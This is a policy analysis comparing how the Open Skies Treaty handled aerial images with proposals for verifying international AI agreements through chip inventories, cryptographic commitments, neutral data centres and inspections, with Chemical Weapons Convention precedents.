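Article IV allows four kinds of sensor and limits the resolution of each. Resolution means the smallest gap between two objects at which a viewer can tell them apart. The limit is 30 centimetres for photographic and video cameras, 50 centimetres for infrared scanners, which record heat, and 3 metres for radar. The aircraft must fly high enough to comply with these limits.

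In practice, the cameras are less sharp than the treaty text suggests. Dunay and colleagues report that the Consultative Commission later treated 30 centimetres as the width of a single pixel. An analyst can then distinguish two objects only if they are about 60 centimetres apart. That is enough to tell a tank from a truck or a car, and *Open Skies in turbulence* adds combat aircraft to what analysts can reliably identify. The images are too coarse for detailed technical analysis.

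Two other rules in Article IV protect the host. All sensors must be commercially available to every member, so a state cannot bring secret equipment that others cannot examine. The aircraft also may not carry equipment for intercepting electronic signals, roughly the kind that American operatives reportedly hid in UNSCOM's camera system in Iraq.

### The Soviet proposal for common processing

The treaty might have had a central office to process its data. *Soviets Back Bush Idea of Unarmed Air Surveillance* (Los Angeles Times, 1990) reported that when negotiations opened in Ottawa in February 1990, the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, said that states should share what the flights collected. A Los Angeles Times opinion piece from the same year describes Moscow as seeking a common data processing centre. According to the Canadian group Science for Peace, the Eastern bloc wanted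 standard equipment on all aircraft and a multinational group to process the data.

The Western states had better sensors and better analysis, and they wanted to take the data home. The opinion piece complains that the Pentagon's preferences had turned a confidence-building plan into an intelligence-gathering one. At the end of the Ottawa round, the Soviet deputy foreign minister, Victor Karpov, was still calling on NATO to compromise more on shared information and common sensors (the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Objections Cloud Optimism for Early Accord on ‘Open Skies’*).

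The final treaty took something from each side.

| Subject | Soviet or Eastern position in 1990 | Western position in 1990 | Treaty of 1992 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | Standard equipment on every aircraft | Observer brings its own | Observer brings its own unless the host supplies one |
| Sensors | Optical cameras and coarse radar | Up to 12 types | Four types, with limits on resolution |
| Processing | Common centre or multinational group | Each observer at home | Observer or host, with the other watching |
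| Access to data | Equal for all | Reluctance to share raw data | Images for both sides; copies for other members on request |
| Closed areas | Allowed for national security | None | None |
| Number of flights | Equal for all countries | Based on a country's size | Different totals, but equal between any two states |

NATO softened its position on sharing raw data and on aircraft ownership between 1990 and 1991. Dunay and colleagues link this partly to a lower estimate of the Soviet threat and partly to a separate dispute over Soviet weapons. Before signing a treaty on conventional forces in Europe in November 1990, the Soviet Union had moved more than 55,000 heavy weapons east of the Urals, where inspectors could not go. An Open Skies treaty that covered Siberia would let other states look for them.

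The Soviet Union had its own reason to compromise, because its military feared that foreign aircraft would carry hidden sensors. The US secretary of state, James Baker, and Shevardnadze agreed that the Soviet Union would open its whole territory, including prohibited airspace, and that in exchange the observed state would gain the taxi option. Talks stalled again until the failed Moscow coup of August 1991, after which the Soviet delegation became much more flexible.

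The common centre was probably dropped because the Soviet Union could get most of what it wanted without one. Its main demand was equal access to the data, which duplicates provided. Film also reduced the West's advantage in processing, since an analyst with modest equipment could study a photograph. The Warsaw Pact had collapsed, and its former members wanted to fly over Soviet territory as independent states. A central archive would have required all these governments to agree on its staff, budget and rules when they weren't sure which successor states would join.

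### Why states let foreigners photograph everything

Reciprocity mattered a great deal, especially to Moscow. Dunay and colleagues say that Soviet strategists greatly valued flying over the United States, which they could do in no other way. An analysis prepared for the Russian parliament before ratification argued that the treaty would partly offset the West's advantage in collecting information, and estimated that it would provide 6–7% of all the information Russia obtained. Russia could also get this information cheaply, because it could rent its aircraft to members that had none.

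Before negotiations started, US defence and intelligence officials thought that one Warsaw Pact flight a week over the United States, with enough notice, would not pose an unacceptable risk to secret programmes. The eventual ceiling was 42 flights a year, slightly less than one a week.

The United States and Russia already had spy satellites, so they lost less secrecy than the treaty's wording suggests. States without satellites gained more, because they could now get pictures without relying on Washington. In trial flights before the treaty entered into force, foreign aircraft flew over the White House, the launch sites at Cape Canaveral and Russian missile silos.

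The host's monitors on board can see whether the crew is keeping to the route and using only the agreed sensors. The host can see from its copy of the images exactly what the other side has learned, including anything the host failed to hide, and can use the same images to answer a false accusation. Neither the monitors nor the copy gives the host control over the originals once they have gone abroad.

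### Kaliningrad, Georgia and the charge of targeting

A host state cannot recall images already taken, but it can try to prevent new ones by restricting flights. Russia limited the length of flights over Kaliningrad, its heavily armed territory between Poland and Lithuania, which made the area harder to cover in a single mission. It also set altitude restrictions over Moscow and refused flights over Chechnya, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington think tank.

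The Georgian restriction depended on Article VI of the treaty, which bars aircraft from flying within ten kilometres of the border of a non-member state. Georgia is a member, so the rule should not have applied along its border with Russia. But Russia recognised two breakaway Georgian regions, Abkhazia and South Ossetia, as independent states in 2008, and neither belongs to the treaty. Russia could therefore claim that a ten-kilometre strip was closed to flights, although nearly every other member regarded it as open, and accepting that claim would have meant treating the two regions as countries.

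The United States took these complaints to the Consultative Commission, which resolved some of them. According to the US Congressional Research Service (2019), the United States also retaliated by limiting the length of flights over Hawaii and withdrawing access to two air force bases that Russian missions had used.

When the United States announced its withdrawal in May 2020, Secretary of State Mike Pompeo also said that Russia appeared to be using the images to help target critical infrastructure in the United States and Europe with conventional precision weapons.

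If the charge is true, Russia broke the rule on purposes in Article IX, but a photograph of a power station would not prove it. The treaty lets states photograph any point on a member's territory, and Dunay and colleagues list transport and industry among the things analysts can properly assess. The violation would occur later, when an officer in a Russian military office added the power station to a target list. The ban on live transmission would not prevent this, because images of a fixed site remain useful for targeting after a delay.

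The charge is plausible, since a military with such pictures has good reason to use them, but Pompeo's statement did not prove it. Russia could also have found the same power stations with its own satellites or on a public map.

### Russia's demand for guarantees

After the American withdrawal took effect on 22 November 2020, Russia could no longer fly over the United States, but America's allies could still fly over Russia. Moscow, which had demanded in 1990 that all members share the images, now wanted to be certain that the remaining members would not share them with Washington.

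The journal Riddle records that Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov had already asked US allies for "solid guarantees" in July. On 12 November, Foreign Minister Sergey Lavrov demanded that members confirm in writing that they would not prohibit flights over any part of their territory, including areas with American bases, and that they commit to not passing data from flights over Russia to the United States.

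In mid-December Russia's delegation in Vienna asked the members to confirm in writing that they would keep the data confidential (Sputnik, *Russia Asks Parties to Open Skies Treaty to Guarantee Secrecy*, 2020). It also submitted a draft decision on data security. Graef dates the submission to 11 December in *The withdrawal of Russia from the Treaty on Open Skies*, but to November in his Carnegie article. The members agreed to discuss the draft on 25 January 2021.

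On 17 December President Putin said that flights by NATO members would "make everything available to our US partners". Five days later the Russian foreign ministry sent an unexpected note that gave the other members until 1 January to accept the draft in a legally binding form. If they did not, Russia would begin to withdraw. They had ten days, over Christmas, to commit to a text they had not yet discussed.

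Sixteen European members, including Germany and France, rejected the ultimatum on 30 December but offered to continue talks in the Commission. Some others sent similar replies individually, and some did not reply. The members supported better data security in principle. They denied planning to pass images to Washington and thought Russia was mainly trying to embarrass the United States.

Russia announced on 15 January 2021 that it was starting the domestic steps to withdraw from the treaty. NATO immediately accused it of having applied the treaty selectively for some time (the Arms Control Association's *Russia May Leave Open Skies Treaty*). Russian officials kept open the possibility of staying if the United States returned. On 27 May the Biden administration told Moscow that the United States would not rejoin, and blamed Russia's failure to return to compliance (Congressional Research Service's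 *The Open Skies Treaty*).

Russia gave formal notice of withdrawal on 18 June 2021. At the conference that the treaty requires after such a notice, Ryabkov said that the refusal of written guarantees had influenced the decision. He told the other members, "The train has left," according to the Arms Control Association's *Members Discuss Open Skies Treaty After Russia Withdraws*. Russia's membership ended on 18 December.

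#### Did Russia have a case?

Under Article IX, members must already make the data available "to States Parties", and only for the treaty's purposes. Giving it to a state that has left would be hard to reconcile with either condition. But the article does not expressly ban passing images to outsiders, as Russia's draft would have done. Russia was reasonable to ask for a ban but not to demand one in ten days.

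Graef doubts that security was Russia's main motive, because Open Skies images would have added little to what American satellites already showed Washington. He thinks Russia cared more about having equal status with the United States. He also criticises the European governments for waiting for Biden to rejoin or Moscow to back down instead of taking the Russian concern seriously.

The loss of reciprocity was a stronger argument for Russia than the secrecy of the images. Russia had allowed foreign observation flights partly in return for flights over the United States, although Graef calculates that these made up only 12% of its missions. When the United States left the treaty in November 2020, Russia lost those flights, and no agreement with America's allies could restore them. Russia also had to rely on America's closest allies not to share their images with Washington.

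### Can any rule control a copy?

The guarantees Russia wanted would have been almost impossible to check. Graef concludes that they would not have prevented illegal sharing or created more trust than the treaty already did. If Poland gave a picture to an American officer, Poland's own copy would look the same afterwards. An analyst in Warsaw could also study the picture and tell a colleague in Washington how many tanks it showed, without handing over the image.

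Russia could more easily have checked compliance with its other demand, that members allow flights over American bases. It would have known at once if a member refused a flight, and could have said so publicly.

The observing state might be able to trace a leak by hiding a slightly different pattern in the file it sends to each buyer. If a file appeared in a newspaper, the pattern would show whose copy it was. But an intelligence service that receives a stolen or borrowed image seldom publishes it, and the observing state would have to persuade everyone that the marks had not altered the evidence.

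Stricter custody could have made copying harder, though officials could still have remembered what they saw. Members could have been allowed to view the images only in a guarded room, or on a central computer that recorded every search. This would have resembled the common centre of 1990, and small states would have lost much of their independence because they could no longer study the images at home.

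A rule against sharing still has some effect. A government that wants to stay in the treaty cannot openly cite or publish improperly obtained images, and civil servants may refuse an order that is plainly illegal. These restraints weaken when the receiving state is a close ally and both expect the sharing to stay secret. They also depend on continued membership. Article XV requires six months' notice of withdrawal but does not require a departing state to return or destroy its images. The United States therefore kept the images it had collected over Russia when it left, as Russia did with those it had collected over Europe.

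The limits on collection are more reliable because they apply before a copy exists. No recipient can recover a detail that the camera was too coarse to record. An AI treaty could limit power readings in the same way, by taking them too rarely to reveal what a data centre was computing. Training logs would be harder to limit, because removing the sensitive detail might also remove the evidence of a violation.

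### What remains of the treaty

The Open Skies Treaty had 34 members before the United States and Russia withdrew. The OSCE, the European security organisation that hosts the Open Skies Consultative Commission's meetings in Vienna, gives the membership as 32 states in *Open Skies Consultative Commission*. That count implies that Belarus stayed, although Russia's foreign ministry had said Belarus would leave too, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Officially Leaves Open Skies Treaty*.

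The remaining members have much less reason to fly. Almost a third of all flights, and more than half of Canada's, had gone over Russia and Belarus, and NATO members do not inspect one another. Interest could shift to Belarus, Ukraine, Georgia and Bosnia, but Belarus said it would neither make nor receive flights in 2022.

At the end of 2021, the members had not agreed on how to distribute the next year's flights. Some had applied to fly over Russia, which refused because it was leaving the treaty. Only eight states had certified aircraft with sensors. Bulgaria had stopped using its aircraft, Canada and France shared one set of cameras, and Sweden had decided to stop leasing its aircraft to others. Germany and Romania were preparing new aircraft. It is unclear how many flights the members have made since then.

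## Proposals for who would hold monitoring data from AI data centres

Open Skies members could limit how much a camera recorded, but they could not control an image once another state had a copy. Records from an AI data centre could be much more sensitive than aerial photographs, so researchers have looked for ways to check them without handing them over. Some proposals would send only coarse telemetry (routine equipment readings) to an international body. Others rely mainly on inspectors and cameras. The proposal that addresses custody most directly leaves the records with the host state and sends only cryptographic commitments abroad.

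### A monitoring network run by a treaty organisation

*How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari sets out the Uppsala proposal for a Global AI Monitoring Network. A new treaty organisation would run the network, using power-grid, chip export, cloud and company data.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues conclude that an AI treaty with many members needs its own inspectorate, with continuous monitoring as the main source of evidence. They base this design on a database of 99 verification mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties from 1959 to 2015. In treaties between two states, the states inspected each other 95% of the time. Multilateral treaties used inspectors from an international institution 47% of the time, about ten times the rate for bilateral treaties. Institutional inspectors used remote monitoring eight or nine times as often as national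 inspectors did.

These figures show what states have agreed to, but not whether it worked. Based on this record, a treaty between only the United States and China would probably use national inspectors instead.

An unusual reading would automatically trigger an inspection, so the inspection would not depend on anyone being willing to make an accusation. Governments have tended not to demand challenge inspections when a great power backed the suspected state.

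The proposal does not specify who could read the raw data. It calls for "multilateral information sharing", which could mean giving every member all the data, as the test ban organisation does, or circulating only findings, as the IAEA does. The choice matters more for cloud usage data, which might identify a company's customers, than for grid data.

Hosts could send such coarse data at relatively little risk, but it would be relatively weak evidence of compliance. Harack and colleagues note that even detailed power readings from inside a data centre cannot yet reliably show what kind of work the chips are doing, whether or not the operator is trying to hide it.

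The organisation might also struggle to keep its analysts. Inspectors at the IAEA and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. An analyst who had spent years reading one company's telemetry would be an attractive recruit for its competitors.

### Inspectors, cameras and activity logs

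Inspections could start sooner than most of the alternatives. MIRI expects that inspectors could begin almost immediately, using current technology, to count the chips in a data centre, examine them for tampering and set up cameras. The cameras would mainly show whether any declared chips left the building. A treaty would still have to specify whether the images were sent abroad or kept on site.

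Counting chips doesn't show what they are computing. MIRI's longer report, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describes a way to check this called "compute accounting". The data centre keeps a registry of its chips' activities, and the verifier re-runs some of the declared work in a data centre that both sides trust. The aim is to show that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a violation.

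100,000 chips running for 30 days provide 72 million chip-hours. If the verifier can account for 71 million, the missing million equals about 1,400 chips running all month. Whether that gap is acceptable depends on what the treaty bans.

Another of the report's suggestions largely avoids the custody problem. Engineers could give a group of, say, 128 chips fast links to one another but only a slow link to the outside. The slow link would carry text to and from users but not the much larger updates that chips exchange when they train a model together. Inspectors would check the equipment and cabling without needing to see any code, so nobody would have to store a log of the chips' work. A treaty that only banned large training runs might need little more, but the method would not reveal how people use a model that already exists.

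Baker and colleagues propose combining six sources of evidence: security features in chips, network taps, sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They want each to be able to reveal a violation largely independently of the others. This also spreads custody of the evidence, because the verifier keeps what employees have already told it even if the host withholds its network records.

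One proposal would let employees check their company's declarations without giving the verifier a copy. The company loads the declarations onto a supervised computer. An engineer reads the parts about her own work while a representative of each side watches from where neither can see the screen. The verifier keeps only a cryptographic commitment to the file, which it can use to check that the company makes the same declarations elsewhere. If the file is false, the engineer can report it.

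*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) would rely on national regulators instead. Auditors of the largest data centres would receive anonymised usage reports, and an international agency would monitor the national systems. In one version, an auditor sends a cryptographic puzzle to randomly chosen chips. A late answer may mean the chip is busy with an undeclared training run, but the auditor learns nothing about the content of its work.

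Host governments would find this arrangement the least intrusive, because no foreigner would have to hold the reports. But the international agency would depend on evidence from the government whose compliance is in question. This dependence is tolerable if the worry is that a company is evading its regulator, but much less so if the worry is that the government is secretly building AI for its own armed forces.

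### Which IAEA tools could transfer

*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) assesses 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate states' nuclear programmes. For each, it considers whether an AI equivalent would be technically, institutionally and politically feasible, and how soon it could start. It discusses three tools at length.

- A database of public information gets a high rating. The IAEA's version collects news, scientific papers, company announcements and social media posts twice a day, and analysts confirm or discard each item. Independent researchers could build one for AI without any government's permission.
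- Voluntary reporting gets a medium rating. States sometimes give the IAEA more trade data than they have to, and AI companies already publish documents about their models' abilities and risks. They could add incident reports or the results of safety tests, but only if they chose to.
- Confidential hardware inventories get a low rating for now. Like the accounts of nuclear material that states send the IAEA, they would itemise a data centre's chips, memory, storage, networking and cooling equipment.

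Of the three, only the hardware inventory requires an outside body to hold secrets, and Krawec rates it lowest. She considers the idea conceptually sound and expects that confidentiality might make developers more willing to take part, but she rates it low because no authority has the power to demand the lists. A treaty could create one, so the rating is a better guide to what researchers can do next year than to what states could negotiate.

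Krawec also recommends that verifiers compare evidence from several sources, as the IAEA does. A public database of chip shipments, for instance, could expose a host that left a building out of its confidential inventory.

### Records at home and commitments abroad

Harack and colleagues try to give the verifier strong evidence without revealing any of the host's secrets. Their design uses two data centres. The ordinary AI work takes place in one, which the host runs on its own territory. A third state or an international institution would control the other, a neutral data centre. Both sides inspect the hardware at both sites and then monitor it for tampering.

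A check would work as follows.

1. The host's data centre trains or runs its models and keeps a readable log, known as plaintext.
2. Equipment that both sides have inspected computes a commitment to each record and sends it to the verifier.
3. When a check is due, the host encrypts the selected records and sends them to the neutral centre.
4. The neutral centre decrypts the records inside protected hardware and computes their commitments again. If these match the ones the verifier already holds, the host has supplied the original records.
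5. Software that both sides have reviewed tests the records against the treaty's rules.
6. Both sides receive the result, but the verifier never sees the records.
7. The neutral centre deletes the records in a way that both sides can check.

The commitments in step 2 could come from the AI chips or from separate network equipment. Some recent chips, such as Nvidia's H100, offer "confidential computing", which keeps data hidden while a program uses it and can prove which program is running. Rivals could find network equipment easier to trust, because engineers can build it from simpler parts and inspect those parts more closely. Harack and colleagues think states could use both methods, so that a cheater would have to defeat both.

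One proposed design lets the host choose when to prove its compliance. A suspicious verifier would want to choose the records itself, preferably at random. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* proposes random checks of this kind, which the verifier can order at any later date while the host still has the records.

A host that knew exactly which questions the verifier's software would put to its model could train the model to pass, so the verifier can keep its test content hidden. The host then has to worry that the hidden content might be designed to extract its data. Harack and colleagues suggest running the host's own tests on that content without revealing it to the host.

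Some tests require the neutral centre to repeat the original computation and get the same answer. This is difficult because computers round their results, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Baker and colleagues give the example of a system that cannot count above 127. If it adds 50 to 127, the total stays at 127, and subtracting 50 then gives 77. If it combines the 50 and the −50 first, it gets 127. A large model does vast numbers of such operations, and a verifier could mistake the resulting differences for cheating. Baker and colleagues find that both sides can avoid the problem by recording the random numbers the model used, processing inputs in the same groups, and using whole-number arithmetic.

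Another limit is that the design can test only rules that software can apply to digital records. On its own, it also cannot verify work in which a model uses outside tools such as the internet, because the model can then exchange data with equipment that is not monitored. This gap is serious because AI systems routinely browse the web.

If software cannot settle a dispute, Harack and colleagues would consider sending in a human assessor, who would read selected records and report only "yes" or "no" for each judgement. Because the assessor would remember what they read, they might have to accept a ban on working for governments or AI companies, or in extreme cases live in isolation for years. Harack and colleagues think such isolation would be unworkable in most situations.

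### An example with 100,000 chips

If a data centre has 100,000 chips and the monitoring equipment produces one 32-byte commitment per chip every minute, the verifier receives 144 million commitments a day, or about 4.6 gigabytes. A year's worth comes to about 1.7 terabytes, which the verifier could keep on a single two-terabyte drive. Baker and colleagues cite a 2024 price of $90 for a drive of that size.

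Full logs would be far larger. If each chip handled 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, at four bytes per token, the text alone would take up about 35 terabytes a day, some 7,500 times as much as the commitments. The true ratio would depend on the model and on what else the logs recorded.

The difference in what a reader could learn is more important than the difference in size.

| What a reader could learn | From the commitments alone | From full logs |
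|---|---|---|
| Whether the monitoring equipment was sending | Yes | Yes |
| How many chips it covered | Yes, with a separate commitment for each chip | Yes |
| Whether the chips were training a model or serving users | No, unless the host adds labels | Usually |
| Which model was running | No | Usually |
| What users typed, or what data trained the model | No | Yes |
| Whether the host later changed a record | Yes, once it produces the record | Only by comparison with an earlier copy |

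A badly designed commitment could still reveal when a chip is idle. If an idle chip produced an identical log every minute, the commitments would also be identical, and the verifier would soon recognise them. The host can prevent this by adding a new random number to each record before the equipment computes the commitment, provided it keeps the number for later checks.

The host could also hide the number of chips by combining commitments in a tree. Software joins the 100,000 codes in pairs and computes a new code from each pair, then repeats the process until one code remains. The host would send only that code each minute, or about 46 kilobytes a day. To prove later that a record was among the 100,000, it would supply the record and up to 17 intermediate codes, which total at most 544 bytes.

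The verifier needs to test very few records. If a share *f* of the records shows forbidden work and the verifier tests *n* at random, the chance of finding at least one violation is 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ. If 1,000 of the 100,000 chips are used for forbidden work, *f* is 1%, and a sample of 300 chip-minutes has a 95% chance of including at least one violation. On the same assumptions, those 300 records hold about 72 megabytes of text. If only ten chips are used for forbidden work, the verifier needs about 30,000 records for a 95% chance.

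The host cannot swap in a clean record after it learns which records the verifier has chosen, because the verifier already holds the commitments. But the calculation assumes that the tests detect every violation in the records they check, and that the equipment covers every chip. A commitment shows that a record has not changed since the equipment processed it, but cannot rule out another room of chips without the equipment, so the design still needs inspectors.

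The neutral centre would need more than the text of 300 records. To repeat a model's work, it would need the model itself, including its weights, which are among the host's most valuable secrets. Checking even a small sample could therefore require the host to send those weights abroad in encrypted form.

### Joint keys

Harack and colleagues suggest joint encryption keys as one way to stop either side from taking data out of a centre. Each side gives a key to equipment at the centre's connection to the outside world, which uses both keys to encrypt everything that leaves. Neither a thief who copied a file nor a government that held only one key could read it. A stricter version encrypts the data twice and requires four keys, two from each side. Another version gives a further key to a neutral party.

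Joint keys give every holder a veto. Under a similar arrangement, neither the IAEA nor Iran could use the camera recordings of 2021 without the other. Harack and colleagues raise the same problem for systems that would license chips to operate. If a licence needs five keys stored in five places, anyone who destroys one of them can block all future licences.

If the host, the verifier and a neutral state each hold one key to an encrypted record, requiring all three keys lets the host prevent anyone from reading it. Cryptographers can instead set a threshold so that any two keys are enough, but the verifier and the neutral state can then read the record against the host's will. The host therefore has to trust the neutral state almost as much as it would have to trust the verifier.

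### The location of the neutral centre

A state would probably prefer to have the centre on its own soil, and its rival would object, because the host can decide which people and equipment reach the building and can listen for stray signals. The host can also seize the building by force, even if foreigners guard it as they would an embassy. Harack and colleagues therefore favour a country that is not closely aligned with either side. They also suggest using several centres in different countries, so that a disputed record could be tested again elsewhere and no single country could threaten to shut the system down.

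In normal operation, nothing would enter or leave unless both sides agreed. Each side might reserve the right to wipe or destroy every device in the centre that can store data, without asking the other. If soldiers broke in, the host could erase its model before they copied it, and the verifier could erase its secret tests.

The same power would let a guilty host erase the copies of its records minutes before an unfavourable result. The host should still have the originals and the verifier would still have the commitments, so the two sides could repeat the test elsewhere. But the host could refuse, or claim that it had detected an intruder. A treaty would need to specify what happens after an unexplained wipe, and might require a new test within days.

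### Security problems that nobody has solved

Harack and colleagues think work on a neutral centre could begin immediately, but they warn that it faces security problems with "no publicly-known robust solutions". They know of no civilian AI data centre that could withstand serious attacks by a state with strong hacking abilities. A neutral centre would be an unusually tempting target because it would briefly hold secrets from both sides. Letting rivals inspect it would also give them more opportunities to find or plant a weakness.

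Confidential computing would not fully solve this, because someone with physical access to a chip might be able to defeat the protection. Harack and colleagues also cite evidence that measuring a chip's power use a thousand times a second can reveal data even while confidential computing is on. Disconnecting the centre from all networks would make remote attacks harder, but each side would have trouble watching for tampering, because monitoring requires some information to leave the building. Harack and colleagues call developing the centre, or discovering that it is infeasible, "a major crux" for AI verification.

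*A system overview* is more pessimistic about hardware and does not rely on chips that both rivals can trust. It cites researchers who hid a malicious change in a chip by altering the chemical treatment of its silicon, without adding or moving any components. The host would test the records in an isolated room inside its own data centre instead of sending them to a neutral country, and nothing confidential would leave, even in encrypted form.

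The room would contain at least three small computer clusters: one that the host trusts, one that the verifier trusts and one from a third party. All three would receive the same records and run the same tests. Glass fibre splitters, which are simple enough for both sides to inspect, would copy each output so that the clusters could compare their answers. A result would leave the room only if the answers matched.

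This removes the danger that a foreign state will seize the host's data, but it gives the host more power to obstruct. The host controls the building, and its own cluster can block an unfavourable result by producing a different one. The mismatch would trigger an investigation, for which the working paper has no agreed procedure yet. The verifier's cluster could also leak one bit of secret information with each deliberate failure, so the two sides would have to agree on how many faults to tolerate.

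### What survives if the host stops cooperating

If a host expelled inspectors, cut the data links or left the treaty, the Uppsala network would keep the data it had already received, since its archive would presumably be abroad. Exporting countries could still report chip sales, but grid data and voluntary telemetry from the host would probably stop. The archive might show that the host had imported 200,000 chips and built a large power supply, but not how it had used the chips.

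If a host state ended inspections, inspectors would keep their chip counts and any pictures they had sent or carried out of the country. The state could withhold recordings still on site, as Iran did. The last chip count would quickly become less useful, because nobody outside the country could tell whether the chips had moved.

Commitments lose the most value as evidence when a host leaves, because they cannot be turned back into records and only the host can produce the originals. If the last test in the example took place on 1 June and the host left on 1 July, the verifier would have about 4.3 billion untested commitments. These would show that the monitoring equipment had been sending data throughout June, but not whether the host had obeyed the treaty. The results of earlier tests would survive, but the neutral centre would have deleted the records behind them.

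The verifier could use the commitments to check whether the host had altered missing records that it handed over a year later, but not to recover records that the host said a fire had destroyed.

*A system overview* treats a missing record as a failed test. This removes the advantage of losing an incriminating file for a host that is still in the treaty. Other governments wouldn't know how serious the violation was, or whether there was one, and a host that has already decided to leave may not care that it failed.

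With daily rather than monthly tests, a departing host could withhold only about a day's untested records. However, the host might want a delay between sensitive work and its verification, especially if the work was military. Random sampling also leaves most records untested, so the verifier could not use them to investigate suspicions that arose later.

The treaty could instead require the host to deposit an encrypted copy of its logs abroad. In the example, that means about 35 terabytes a day, a manageable amount of storage for a large data centre. But the host could still stop anyone from reading the copy if decryption required a key that it held. Under any other arrangement, other parties could read the host's secrets without its consent.

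Other proposals aim to deter states from leaving a treaty. Harack and colleagues suggest that rival states could move some of their ordinary computing into neutral centres in equal steps, so that any state that left would lose part of its computing power. Belfield proposes barring states without a certified regulatory system from importing advanced chips. Neither measure would recover missing records, and an import ban would affect a state that makes its own chips less.

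### The host's own readable copy

The commitment design does little to protect people from their own government, because the host keeps the plaintext. Harack and colleagues say that their system avoids centralising power because the monitored party keeps control of its hardware and data. That is true between states, but within a country the design could give the government access to a readable log of what people ask AI systems and what the systems answer.

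Whether the company or the government holds the log matters a great deal. Verification researchers often plan for the worst case, and *A system overview* assumes that a government and all its domestic companies may work together against the verifier. If so, the government can read whatever the companies keep. In the example, a security service could search 35 terabytes of text a day, including conversations that a company might otherwise delete.

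The verifier benefits if the host keeps records for years, because better software might later reveal a violation that today's tests miss. But users are safer if the company deletes the records after a few days.

Baker and colleagues suggest two ways to store less data. First, the verifier could choose a random sample from the commitments, and the company would store only the matching records. Sampling 300 records a day would shrink the archive in the example from 35 terabytes to 72 megabytes. But if the verifier chose the sample while the work was still under way, the host might change its behaviour for the chosen records. Second, customers with small amounts of data could simply declare that they comply. A large violation would then require an implausible number of small customers to collude.

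A government could still order the company to keep the full log, but it could not claim that the treaty required this.

The other designs create less new material for domestic surveillance. Cameras pointed at server racks record staff rather than users, and the host cannot view the images if only the inspectors have the decryption key. Belfield's puzzles show only whether a chip is busy. Under the Uppsala proposal, the main concern is cloud usage patterns. If the organisation shared raw data with every member, the host government would receive data about its own residents. If the organisation withheld that data from the host, the host could not examine evidence that others might use against it.

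Harack and colleagues mention a domestic arrangement in which a national regulator could build its own "neutral" centre and let companies and civil society groups verify it. The regulator could then check that companies obeyed the law while showing that it could not read their customers' data. This would work only in a country whose government allowed independent groups to inspect its equipment and publish what they found.

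## What likely host states have accepted and refused

No government is known to have said who should hold monitoring data from AI data centres. The best evidence comes from comparable requests to likely host states: what they let inspectors take away, which sites they closed to inspection and whose equipment they trusted. Any conclusion about AI drawn from this is an inference, and a serious accident could change a government's mind. The American record is the most detailed, because the Senate attaches written conditions to treaties and Congress often turns those conditions into law.

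### The American rule on chemical samples

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague visit private companies as well as military sites, as inspectors under an AI treaty would have to. The U.S. Senate (1997) approved the convention on 24 April with 28 conditions. Condition 18 required the president to certify that no sample collected in the United States would go to a laboratory abroad for analysis. President Clinton (1997), in *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*, gave that assurance in almost the same words.

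The Congressional Research Service's *Chemical Weapons Convention*, from 2003, records that senators proposed 33 conditions on the treaty. The administration accepted 28, and the Senate struck out the other five. The administration, which badly wanted the treaty, therefore supported the ban on exporting samples.

A chemical sample can show whether a plant makes weapons, but its impurities may also show a competitor which ingredients and process the company uses. Under the convention, inspectors test samples on site where they can, but they may also send them to approved laboratories elsewhere. At least two laboratories then analyse each sample to check each other's results. The American rule would require these laboratories to be in the United States.

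The convention already allowed some records to stay with the host. Under the OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information*, confidential information normally goes to the organisation's premises, but a member's national authority can hold some of it. Photographs and plans that inspectors need only for one site can stay at that site under lock and key. Inspectors must also remove as little confidential information as they can.

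The annex also lets a state designate its own information as confidential and gives it at least 30 days' notice before an employee receives clearance to see that information. Staff sign secrecy agreements that last until five years after they leave. However, the organisation accepts no liability for a leak by its staff.

The Senate wanted stronger remedies. Under condition 16, if an OPCW employee deliberately leaked an American company's secrets and caused it a loss, the organisation's head would have to waive the employee's immunity, or the United States would withhold half of its annual contribution until the matter was settled. The *Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998* also lets a company claim compensation from the American government for secrets lost through an inspection. Once the company has made an initial case, the government has to disprove it.

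The same act writes the sample ban into law. It also requires an FBI agent to accompany every inspection team and bars employees of the federal environmental and workplace safety agencies from doing so. Congress presumably wanted to assure companies that treaty inspections would not be used to search for pollution offences. AI companies could ask for a similar separation between treaty monitors and the agencies that regulate them.

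An owner may refuse entry for any reason, and the government must then get a warrant. For a challenge inspection, which another member requests because it suspects a violation, the government needs a criminal warrant based on probable cause. The act also forbids the government from making a company waive its constitutional rights as a condition of a federal contract. If Congress took the same approach to AI, treaty drafters could not assume that every American data centre would let foreigners install a permanent monitoring device.

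Finally, section 307 lets the president refuse any inspection that may threaten national security. The convention has no such exception. According to the Congressional Research Service, supporters of the convention told Congress that using this power could put the United States in breach, and that its mere existence would encourage other states to copy it. They made a similar complaint about the sample ban, which they thought would undermine confidence in the results.

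Senators who would not let a sample vial leave the United States would probably also object to sending records and model weights to a neutral data centre abroad, even in encrypted form. The parallel is imperfect because a foreign laboratory can run any test on a vial, while the centre would run only agreed software. But the potential loss is also greater, since stolen weights would reveal a developer's main product and a vial might reveal one plant's process. Cryptographic commitments reveal so little that the American rule on samples offers no obvious reason to keep them in the country.

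### The national security exclusion

The United States also accepts IAEA safeguards, although as a nuclear-weapon state it has no duty to. In 1967, President Johnson offered to open American nuclear facilities to inspection, except those with national security significance. According to Secretary of State Colin Powell in *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement* (2002), countries such as Germany and Japan worried that inspections would raise their costs and expose their commercial secrets while American companies faced neither problem. Powell called the offer "critical" to getting these countries to accept the NPT.

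The United States made a similar offer when the agency was negotiating the Additional Protocol in the 1990s. It signed its own protocol in 1998, but that protocol entered into force only in 2009. By March 2002, 61 states had signed protocols.

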